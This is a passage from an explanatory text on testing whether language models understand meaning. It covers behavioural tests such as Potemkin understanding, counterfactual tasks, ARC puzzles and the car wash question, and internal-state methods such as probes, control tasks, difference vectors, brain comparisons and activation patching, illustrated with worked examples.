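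*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can tell if a conclusion follows from a metaphorical sentence. They generally did better when the sentence and the conclusion were shorter and shared more words. The study suggests that this overlap may explain strong results that look like a grasp of metaphor. That would fit the first of McCoy and colleagues' rules, but the evidence is only a correlation. Longer sentences with fewer shared words may simply be harder, for people as well as models. Minimal pairs would separate the explanations by changing whether the conclusion follows while keeping the number of shared words the same.

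All these results come from models released by the end of 2025, and developers have since replaced several of them. A low score from one of those models is a reason to test its successor on the same kinds of pairs, with new sentences, before drawing conclusions about what the successor understands.

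## Behavioural tests of use in new situations

A model that passes a test made of minimal pairs may still have learned only how to answer that kind of question. Someone who understands "sell" can say who has Anna's bicycle after she sells it. They can also tell a sale from a loan, make up an example of a sale, and see that Anna can no longer lend the bicycle to a friend. We expect people to have these abilities together because they all draw on the same knowledge. If a model has one of them without the others, it is less clear that it has that knowledge.

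Behavioural tests are most useful when a model can't pass them by repeating familiar wording. The definition of a haiku as a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables appears on so many web pages that a model can give it by repeating a common sentence. Hardly any pages contain a haiku about a parking fine that ends with the word "Tuesday", so the model has to use the definition to write one.

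### Defining a concept and then using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model defined a concept, such as the sunk cost fallacy. It then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

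The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had given a correct definition, they still got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They misjudged just over a quarter of the examples. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

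The term "Potemkin understanding" comes from Potemkin villages, façades that hide the lack of anything behind them. Mancoridis and colleagues define it formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant string as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. H is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

f ∈ H and f = f\* on S together imply f = f\* everywhere

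Suppose people only ever think that a haiku's lines have 5-7-5 or 5-8-5 syllables. Asking how many syllables the second line has would then be a keystone, because anyone who says "seven" must understand the rule. But a model may interpret the rule in a way that no person does. It could say "seven" and still accept poems with eight syllables in that line, so its correct answer doesn't show that it understands the rule. School and professional exams have the same problem when models take them, because they rely on people misunderstanding things in a limited number of ways.

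One objection to the study is that people also define things they can't use. A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and complains that the study has no human baseline. Its author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. But the models qualified for the later tasks by giving a correct definition, so they should be compared with people who can give one, and some of those people would presumably fail too. Regardless of how people would do, the study shows that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept.

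The same gap appears when models reason about what other people believe. A model might correctly answer that Anna doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On the SimpleToM benchmark, models did 21 to 72 percentage points worse at applying beliefs than at stating them, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). Better prompts or worked examples closed part of the gap, so some of the models had knowledge that they didn't use without this help. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that models may apply their knowledge of beliefs only when a question looks like a standard problem about beliefs. It also notes that many people know the rules of chess but can't play out a few moves in their heads.

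### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A tester can also keep the task and change one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks that models of the time performed well. They asked for sums in number bases other than ten, for chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and for programs in an invented version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero.

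In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 62, we start with the units, where 7 + 2 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9. A model that falls back on ordinary addition answers 89, which is not a valid base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

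A wrong answer could also mean that the model didn't understand the instruction. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked easier questions that depend on the same change, such as which number comes next (in base 9, 20 follows 18). If a model gets these questions right but the sums wrong, it has understood the new rule but can't apply it correctly in the sums.

GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance with the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than with the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. People brought up on base 10 would make more mistakes in base 9 too, so a drop in accuracy is compatible with understanding addition. The drop is stronger evidence against understanding if people cope with the same change. Science News' *Why large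 language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes such a case. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles using alphabets with the letters reordered. If "b" and "u" swap places, for example, the letter after "t" is "b". People did well with both the normal and the changed alphabets, but the GPT models did worse with the changed ones.

Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which should make a sum in base 9 much easier, but they can still depend on familiar details. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on puzzles from the ARC-AGI series. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the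 grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" lowered average accuracy over two runs from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The symbols don't change any puzzle's rule, so GPT-5.2 seems to have relied partly on the digits. Beger and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on ARC puzzles in the usual format. Or the model may read rows of punctuation less accurately. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a format it had probably seldom seen, so it can't have relied only on the digits.

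### Which rule the model used

François Chollet created the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a solver can infer a new rule from very few examples. Standard scoring counts only the final grid. Beger and colleagues also asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule in words. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles based on concepts such as "inside and outside".

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number representing each shape's colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but it could fail if the colours were numbered differently.

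o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles when given text grids and programming tools. About 27% of those correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. If none of those rules were the intended one, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

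A stated rule is useful evidence only if it matches what the model did. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid followed the stated rule, even when the grid was wrong. This is reassuring, but a model could still produce the grid by one method and state a different rule that happens to fit it.

Solving one test grid is weak evidence that a model has the right rule for a puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It got 63% of the grids right overall. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles (0.63¹⁰), so it probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly correct one for many others. The study tested only models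 with public parameters, so stronger commercial models may be more consistent.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, combined these puzzles with the Potemkin test. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
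- work backwards from a final grid to a possible starting one.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved between 84% and 89% of the original puzzles in the usual way, and two other models solved 63% and 73%. The five models succeeded at all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the original puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of the 50 puzzles written for the study.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 85% of the time on each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time. *PotARCin* also reports that models often contradicted a rule they had programmed correctly. But each task began in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to infer the rule again, mostly on a low reasoning setting. A person would have remembered the rule. There was also no formal human study. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or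 three colleagues could solve it in the usual way, so we don't know how many people would pass all five tasks. A fairer test would let the model see its earlier work and give people the same tasks.

Using several different tasks is still worthwhile. In a small comparison on 20 puzzles, five different tasks exposed a failure by GPT-5.4 in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one task repeated five times.

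### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that don't tell the player what counts as winning. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that people can solve every game, though that doesn't necessarily mean every person can. The score depends on how efficiently a system plays compared with people, so winning by long trial and error earns less credit.

The leading AI systems scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the full benchmark in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached the 62.7% mentioned earlier, or 99.9% with the harness that preserved its reasoning. Within six months, the March score was out of date as evidence that AI systems can't learn unfamiliar games.

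The harness matters because these games require memory. A player who lost most of their notes after every move might have to keep working out what the blue button does, despite being no less intelligent than a player who kept them. The 99.9% therefore measures Astra and its harness together. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because they all get the same help, but the other harness is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, who remember their earlier reasoning.

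Both scores are evidence that Astra can discover rules and goals by exploring, at least in games like these. We can't learn much from them about whether it understands words, because the designers avoided using language.

### The car wash question

In early 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. The question contains no difficult words, but answering it correctly requires recognising the speaker's goal and that he needs the car there to achieve it.

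*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared how likely seven models were to answer "walk" or "drive" without reasoning first. Six were more likely to answer "walk" in all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B was more likely to answer "drive" every time. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. The models' answer probabilities also changed with distance in much the same way as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. This shows poor sensitivity to meaning, because the goal should decide the answer.

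Models can have the relevant knowledge and not use it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when its instructions consisted only of a structure for reasoning, but in at most 30% of trials when the same structure was part of a longer set of instructions.

It is less clear whether current models still fail. In IBM Think's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the failures come mostly from small models or ones with "thinking" switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because models have learned the answer from Reddit. These are expert opinions, not test results, and *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) includes examples of wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek.

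If Danilevsky is right, a correct answer to the original question is now weak evidence, since the model may remember it. A better test would add a speaker who wants to buy a gift voucher at the car wash 50 metres away. He can walk, so a model that has only learned to say "drive" whenever someone mentions a car wash would get it wrong.

### Comparing models with people fairly

Psychologists distinguish performance on a test from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A score can overestimate or underestimate competence. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule was to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude instead looked for the least common colours and chose the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to give the right grid. When Beger and colleagues showed Gemini the puzzles as images, it produced the right grid only 5.8% of the time but stated the intended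 rule 23.5% of the time, so it seems to have understood many of the puzzles that it couldn't complete.

People also make mistakes on ConceptARC, and their measured accuracy depends on how attempts are counted. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports human accuracy of 91%. Beger and colleagues used data from the same group of participants but counted only first attempts, and got 73%. o3's 75.6% is therefore slightly above human accuracy by the second count, but well below it by the first.

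The people in that study also saw coloured pictures and drew their answers, whereas the models' best scores came from grids of digits. If people had received digits, they might have used some of the same numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are criticising the assumption that a high score means humanlike reasoning, and that the models' rules are evidence against it however people would have done with digits. For a direct comparison, a tester should give people and models the same information, instructions, practice and number of attempts, and let both keep notes.

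Even in a fair comparison, a model may fail in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues treat such failures as a sign that the model's apparent understanding is an illusion, but they also say that models may comprehend concepts in fundamentally different ways from people. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends the related view that imitating human reasoning step by step can produce new information and so counts as reasoning in its own right. It adds that it is odd to demand flawless reasoning from models on problems most people would also get wrong.

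Consistency helps to decide between these views. If a model has a different but stable concept, its answers should agree with each other. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which is hard to explain by an unusual but stable concept. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time, but it wasn't consistent at everything. When it wrote and answered its own questions on various subjects and then graded the answers, its grades were wrong about a third of the time.

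A model may consistently use a concept other than the one it is claimed to understand. If Gemini always sorted shapes by size and colour number, it would understand a pattern in the digits, which might be useful for some purposes, but it wouldn't necessarily understand "top" and "bottom" in those puzzles. A tester could check this by changing the colours and sizes while leaving the objects where they are, and seeing whether Gemini still removed the same two.

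## Looking for meaning in internal states

Testers can change a puzzle and compare a network's answers. If they have access to the network's internal states, they can also check whether those states record a property, such as which shape is at the top or who saved whom. Developers of commercial models seldom give outsiders this access, so most of the research uses smaller models with public parameters.

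### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property off a network's internal states. Suppose the property is whether the lawyer is the agent in sentences about a lawyer and an author. The tester would take four steps:

1. Run the model on a few thousand sentences and save its internal state at one layer, for example the vector for the final full stop.
2. Label each saved state 1 if the lawyer does the saving, and 0 if the author does.
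3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the state alone, without changing the language model.
4. Test the classifier on new sentences, preferably with new verbs and sentence structures.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. If h is the internal state, the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Training sets the weights and the constant b. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. This makes p about 0.82, so the probe's answer is the lawyer.

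Real states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is why the test needs new sentences. A linear probe with 1,000 weights can almost always fit any labels on up to 1,001 sentences, even labels chosen by coin toss. A probe can therefore score perfectly on its training sentences even if the states don't encode what the labels describe.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new sentences doesn't completely solve the problem, because they often contain words from the probe's training data. A probe trained to detect whether a noun names a living thing could memorise that "lawyer" and "dog" go in one group and "bicycle" in the other. It would then score well on new sentences containing those words, even if the model's states identified each word without recording whether it named a living thing.

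In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to check for this. The tester gives each word an arbitrary label, the same one in every sentence, and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the second probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with each word.

Suppose the first probe gets 92% for living things and the second gets 60% for the arbitrary labels. The 32-point difference is good evidence that the model's states group living things together, because an arbitrary grouping of the same words is much harder to read from them. If the second probe instead gets 90%, this kind of probe can learn almost any grouping, and the 92% is very weak evidence about the model. The states might still distinguish living things, but to find out, the tester would need a simpler probe or test words that the probe never saw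 in training.

Yetman's account of representation requires that the model use the information, which even the first result doesn't show. Testing for use means altering the model's internal states, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello.

### Probing for what a program does

The meaning of a program is easier to define than the meaning of a word. One standard definition is the sequence of states the program goes through when it runs. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used this definition to test whether a language model could learn meaning from text.

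The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each program in the training text followed five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but the text never showed the grid partway through. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

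As the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard used probes to read from its internal states which way the robot would be facing, where it would be relative to its starting point, and whether there would be an obstacle in front of it. The best probe's combined score was 82.3%. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

A probe could also get these results if the model's states contained only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, and the probe had learned to run the program itself. Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the commands meant and trained new probes on the same internal states. One version swapped left and right, and the other changed every command, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. If the states contained only the grid and the commands, probes should have learned the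 new meanings as easily as the old ones. Random labels couldn't test this, because no rules would connect them to the commands.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, which is evidence that the model's states contain more than a list of commands. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. When all the commands change, four of the five turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction is harder to follow whatever the states contain. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the robot's new path is often a mirror image of the old one, and a probe can easily convert one into the other. The two-layer probe also reached 76.1% with meanings the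 model was not trained on, so a high score from a powerful probe is weak evidence without this kind of comparison.

The result counts against Bender and Koller's reply about tests of a program's output, because nobody had equipped this model to interpret the examples. But the grids were also text, so the study doesn't show that a model could connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

### Impossible and merely unlikely events

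A reader who understands "Someone cooled a drink with snow" can tell that this is unusual but possible, that cooling a drink with fire is impossible, and that cooling it with yesterday makes no sense. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these distinctions in 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

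Their method was even simpler than a linear probe. They took pairs of sentences, one impossible and one improbable, and subtracted one internal state from the other at the final full stop. Averaging the results gave a difference vector:

v = average of (h_impossible − h_improbable)

For a new pair, Lepori and colleagues calculated h·v for each sentence and classified the one with the higher value as impossible. Guessing would be right half the time. The method only takes averages, so it can't compute anything complicated itself. As a further check, they tried random directions and the directions along which the states vary most.

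In models with at least two billion parameters, the difference vectors matched or outperformed these alternatives. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) reports that the vectors were roughly 85% accurate even at separating improbable events from impossible ones. This distinction was the last to emerge as models grew larger or trained for longer, and young children also find it difficult.

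Some of the test sentences ruled out simple cues. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a list of words can't separate them, although a rule that the first noun must be a person could. In a harder pair, either a traveller or a microscope funded some scientific research. "Microscope" fits the topic better but makes the event impossible. The difference vectors reliably separated the sentences in both kinds of pair, whereas the probability that the models gave each sentence was systematically misleading for the second kind.

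*Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, by Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, had already reported this problem with probabilities. Under certain conditions, all the models tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, assigned higher probabilities to sentences describing impossible events than to sentences describing unlikely ones. One of the impossible events was a brake giving a car a parking ticket. The two studies are compatible because a sentence's probability depends on many things, including how closely its words are related. A model can therefore record that an event is impossible and still assign a higher probability to the sentence describing it than to one describing an unlikely event.

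Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how many people would call an event possible. They give these examples for Gemma 2 9B:

| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who said it was possible | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Only the unit of time changes, and the predictions from the vectors change in the right direction. But it isn't clear exactly what the vectors measure. The vector that separates improbable from impossible events also correlated with how easy people found a sentence to imagine and how grammatical they judged it. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that adding the vectors to a model's states changes what it writes, so the model may use at least some of this information.

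### Reversed roles in models and brains

Researchers can also compare whole internal states, rather than look for one property, to see which sentences produce similar states. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) compared models with brains. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, which is more powerful than those most hospitals use. The sentences came in six sets of 18, and sentences in the same set shared many words. One set included both "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

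For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the brain activity was and how similar each model's representations were, then correlated the two sets of scores. Most of the 5,778 pairs differ so much in wording that even a model that ignores word order can tell the two sentences apart, so the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same set were more informative. About 500 people online also rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

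| Source of similarity scores for the 918 pairs | Correlation with brain activity in language areas | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers, average of five | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the sentence's structure | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate similarity | not reported | 0.838 |

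Fodor and colleagues tested eight transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but the average covers the five they had chosen in advance.

The negative correlations come largely from the reversed sentences. The two sentences about the cameraman contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical and have a similarity of 1. Replacing "brought" with "sold" lowers the similarity, even though everyone keeps the same role. In brain activity, reversing the roles tended to make a bigger difference than changing a word. The transformers' similarities had the same problem as the word averages, though to a lesser extent. An earlier study, *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, had found that matches between models and brain activity depend mostly on the content of the words.

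GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's better than any other method's did. This shows that a language model can take roles into account when someone asks it to compare two sentences. Fodor and colleagues relied on this ability when they used GPT-4 to identify the roles for the method that matched brain activity best. The ratings aren't evidence that GPT-4 works like a brain, because the researchers compared them with people's ratings and not with the scans. GPT-4 was also a different model from the eight transformers.

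A model can record the roles in a sentence even if reversing them barely changes a similarity score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sentence's state consists of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1. Five of them record who did what, and the rest record other things, mainly which words are present. Reversing the roles flips those five numbers, so the cosine similarity between the original and reversed states is (95 − 5)/100, or 0.9. If replacing one word flips 20 numbers, the similarity is (80 − 20)/100, or 0.6. Reversing the roles is the smaller change by this measure, yet a probe that reads the five numbers could identify the agent every time.

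Similarity therefore depends on how much of the state a property takes up, so a tester who wants to know whether the property is there at all should use a probe. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine information about roles into a representation of the whole sentence the way a brain does. They say their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles.

A model's failure to match brain scans is weak evidence that it doesn't understand sentences, because people's own judgements can fail to match them too. Across the 918 pairs, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity, although the raters presumably understood the sentences. Different people did the rating and the reading, and only the raters saw the sentences side by side, which may explain part of the mismatch. eLife judged the evidence in an earlier version of the paper,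 *When word order matters* (2025), to be solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

### Passing information beyond the language system

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that the brain's language areas, in the left frontal and temporal lobes, provide only a shallow understanding based on how people use words. Deep understanding, they say, requires "exportation", which means passing information to other parts of the brain. Some of those parts build models of minds, objects and places, and others deal with perception and movement. For instance, someone who reads that a man moved wet glue from one piece of wood to another may picture him scraping it off with a knife.

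One reason to call the brain's language areas shallow is that they respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Another is that severe damage to them can leave a person's knowledge of the world and ability to reason intact. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because equally strong responses could still have different patterns, which a probe might detect.

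The best evidence for exportation comes from studies of people reading about beliefs. The brain's right temporo-parietal junction responds when people read about what a character thinks, even if they aren't asked about it. It also responds to silent films that require thinking about mental states, so it isn't specific to language. There is much less evidence for other areas. For example, nobody knows whether reading a novel's description of a face activates the area specialised for seeing faces.

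To test this, Casto and colleagues propose choosing a brain area with a specific known function and locating it separately in each person, because its position varies. Researchers could locate an area that processes scenes, for example, by comparing its responses to pictures of scenes and pictures of objects. They would then check whether language raises the area's activity above its resting level. If the theory is right, a vivid description of a room's shape should do so. A positive result still wouldn't prove deep understanding, since the reader might try to imagine the room and fail.

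For machines, Casto and colleagues suggest studying shallow understanding in early models such as GPT-2, and exportation in models with added components for vision, physics or logic. They note that models trained only on text can also develop specialised parts. A tester could adapt the procedure for brains to a model that accepts both pictures and text. The tester would first find internal states that become active when the model predicts from a picture that something will fall, then check whether the same states become active for "The glass is hanging over the edge of the table" but not for "The glass on the table was expensive". The tester could also check whether the model answers questions about the glass more accurately when those states are active.

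If the test succeeded, it would be evidence that the model connects the sentence with what it uses to predict falls. Failure would be harder to interpret. Exportation is a hypothesis about how brains divide up the work, and a machine might understand the sentence while processing its wording and modelling the situation in the same part of the network. Casto and colleagues also point out that researchers don't agree on how to measure depth of understanding from behaviour. Without an agreed measure, it is hard to show that a person or machine has understood something deeply when no exportation occurred.

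### Taxi routes and impossible streets

A model of a situation can also be mostly right but wrong in places. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always produced a legal next turn, and their internal states seemed to encode the taxi's location. On the usual tests, they appeared to have learned the street map.

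Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why legal moves are weak evidence. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are seldom full.

They therefore looked at longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same continuations, and two that end at different corners should differ in at least some of them. Likewise, "Anna sold a bicycle to Ben" and "Ben bought a bicycle from Anna" should allow the same next events, while "Anna bought a bicycle from Ben" should rule out some of those events, such as Ben lending the bicycle to a friend that afternoon.

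The taxi models did much worse on these tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes, it included streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models also navigated badly when the researchers forced them to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of one of these models, trained on random routes, and reached a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the model's states, each with at least 90% accuracy. They also found evidence that the states encode which intersections are connected. They argue that the model has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it.

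The model has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal state, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the taxi's current position weakens, another intersection's representation can become stronger than the correct one. This often does no harm, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar representations. But if the two intersections allow different turns, the model may choose a street that doesn't exist. It did this at least once in 8.5% of rides in the test used to reconstruct the map, and in 25.6% when the researchers forced detours. The first test was also harder than training, since the destination was typically 32 moves away instead of nine.

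Beckmann and colleagues also question what the test with two routes to the same corner measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the model's internal states indicated the correct corner, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model seems to have represented its location correctly at that point and made errors later, during the long continuation.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map by the routes a model will produce, so every impossible turn counts against the map. Beckmann and colleagues also count what the model stores, much as Dr Decode gave EQUATION credit for its formula. They analyse in detail only the model trained on random routes, but they use measures drawn from that analysis to compare models with different designs and training data. A passenger whose driver has to take a detour only needs the routes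 to be right. An engineer trying to fix the model also needs to know about the stored map, because a model that keeps losing its place needs a stronger position signal, and teaching it the streets again may not help.

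## Changing internal states to see what controls the output

An engineer who strengthens the taxi model's position signal is assuming that the model uses that signal to produce its output. A probe can't confirm this, because a network can compute a property without using it.

Suppose a tiny network answers "Who saved someone?" from an internal state of two numbers. The first is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is. The second is 1 if the sentence names the lawyer first and −1 if it names the author first. The output step calculates

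score for "lawyer" = 0 × (first number) + 2 × (second number)

and converts the score into a probability with the same formula as a linear probe. A probe could read the agent from the first number every time. But the output step multiplies that number by zero. "The author was saved by the lawyer" produces the state (1, −1), so the score is −2 and "lawyer" gets a probability of only 0.12. Changing the first number has no effect, while changing the second to 1 raises the probability to 0.88. The network records who did the saving and answers by word order.

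In a real network, nobody can see at a glance which numbers the later layers don't use. Researchers therefore intervene by changing an internal state and observing what happens to the output.

### Swapping a state between two runs

A common kind of intervention, called patching, copies an internal state from one run of the model into another.

1. Run the model on "The lawyer saved the author. Who saved someone?" and save its internal states. This is the clean run.
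2. Run it on "The author saved the lawyer. Who saved someone?" This is the corrupted run, in which "lawyer" is no longer the right answer.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the state at one layer and one token with the state from the same place in the clean run. Let the model calculate the rest as usual.
4. Compare the probability of "lawyer" in the three runs.

The usual score is the normalised effect:

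normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the probability of "lawyer" is 0.7 in the patched run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.9 in the clean run, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The patch has restored three-quarters of the difference in probability between the clean and corrupted runs. An effect of 0 would mean the probability was the same as in the corrupted run.

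A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the state holds 75% of the model's information about roles, because successive layers often pass the same information along, and patches at several layers could each score 0.75. The score also depends on the scale. If we measure log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities, the same three runs give about 0.69. And if the clean and corrupted probabilities were as close as 0.52 and 0.48, a chance shift of 0.02 would count as half the effect.

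Replacing the last state before the output always gives a score of 1, because the answer depends on nothing else, so that score is uninformative. A high score from an earlier layer is more informative, but it doesn't show that the state carries roles, since the clean sentence also names the lawyer first. To separate role from word order, a tester can patch states from several sentences into the run on "The author saved the lawyer".

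| Sentence that supplies the state | Answer if the state carries roles | Answer if it carries the first name |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | Lawyer | Lawyer |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Lawyer | Author |
| The lawyer was saved by the author | Author | Lawyer |

The sentences differ in length, so the tester should take the state from a place they share, such as the full stop. If the answers match the middle column, the state at a particular place in the network controls the output in a way that depends on meaning, because its effect stays the same when only the wording differs and changes when the roles differ.

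### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello is useful for this work because researchers know exactly what the right internal state would be. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move flips every straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and it must flip at least one disc to be legal.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in Othello games written as lists of moves such as "D3, C5". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. They did not give it the rules or a picture of a board. For the version that most later studies use, a program chose each move at random from the legal ones, so the games contained no strategy to learn.

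The network learned to name legal moves almost every time. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. A small neural network probe got under 2% of the squares wrong, while linear probes got about a fifth wrong. Because a neural network probe can compute part of the answer itself, the more important step was to edit the board represented in the network's internal states.

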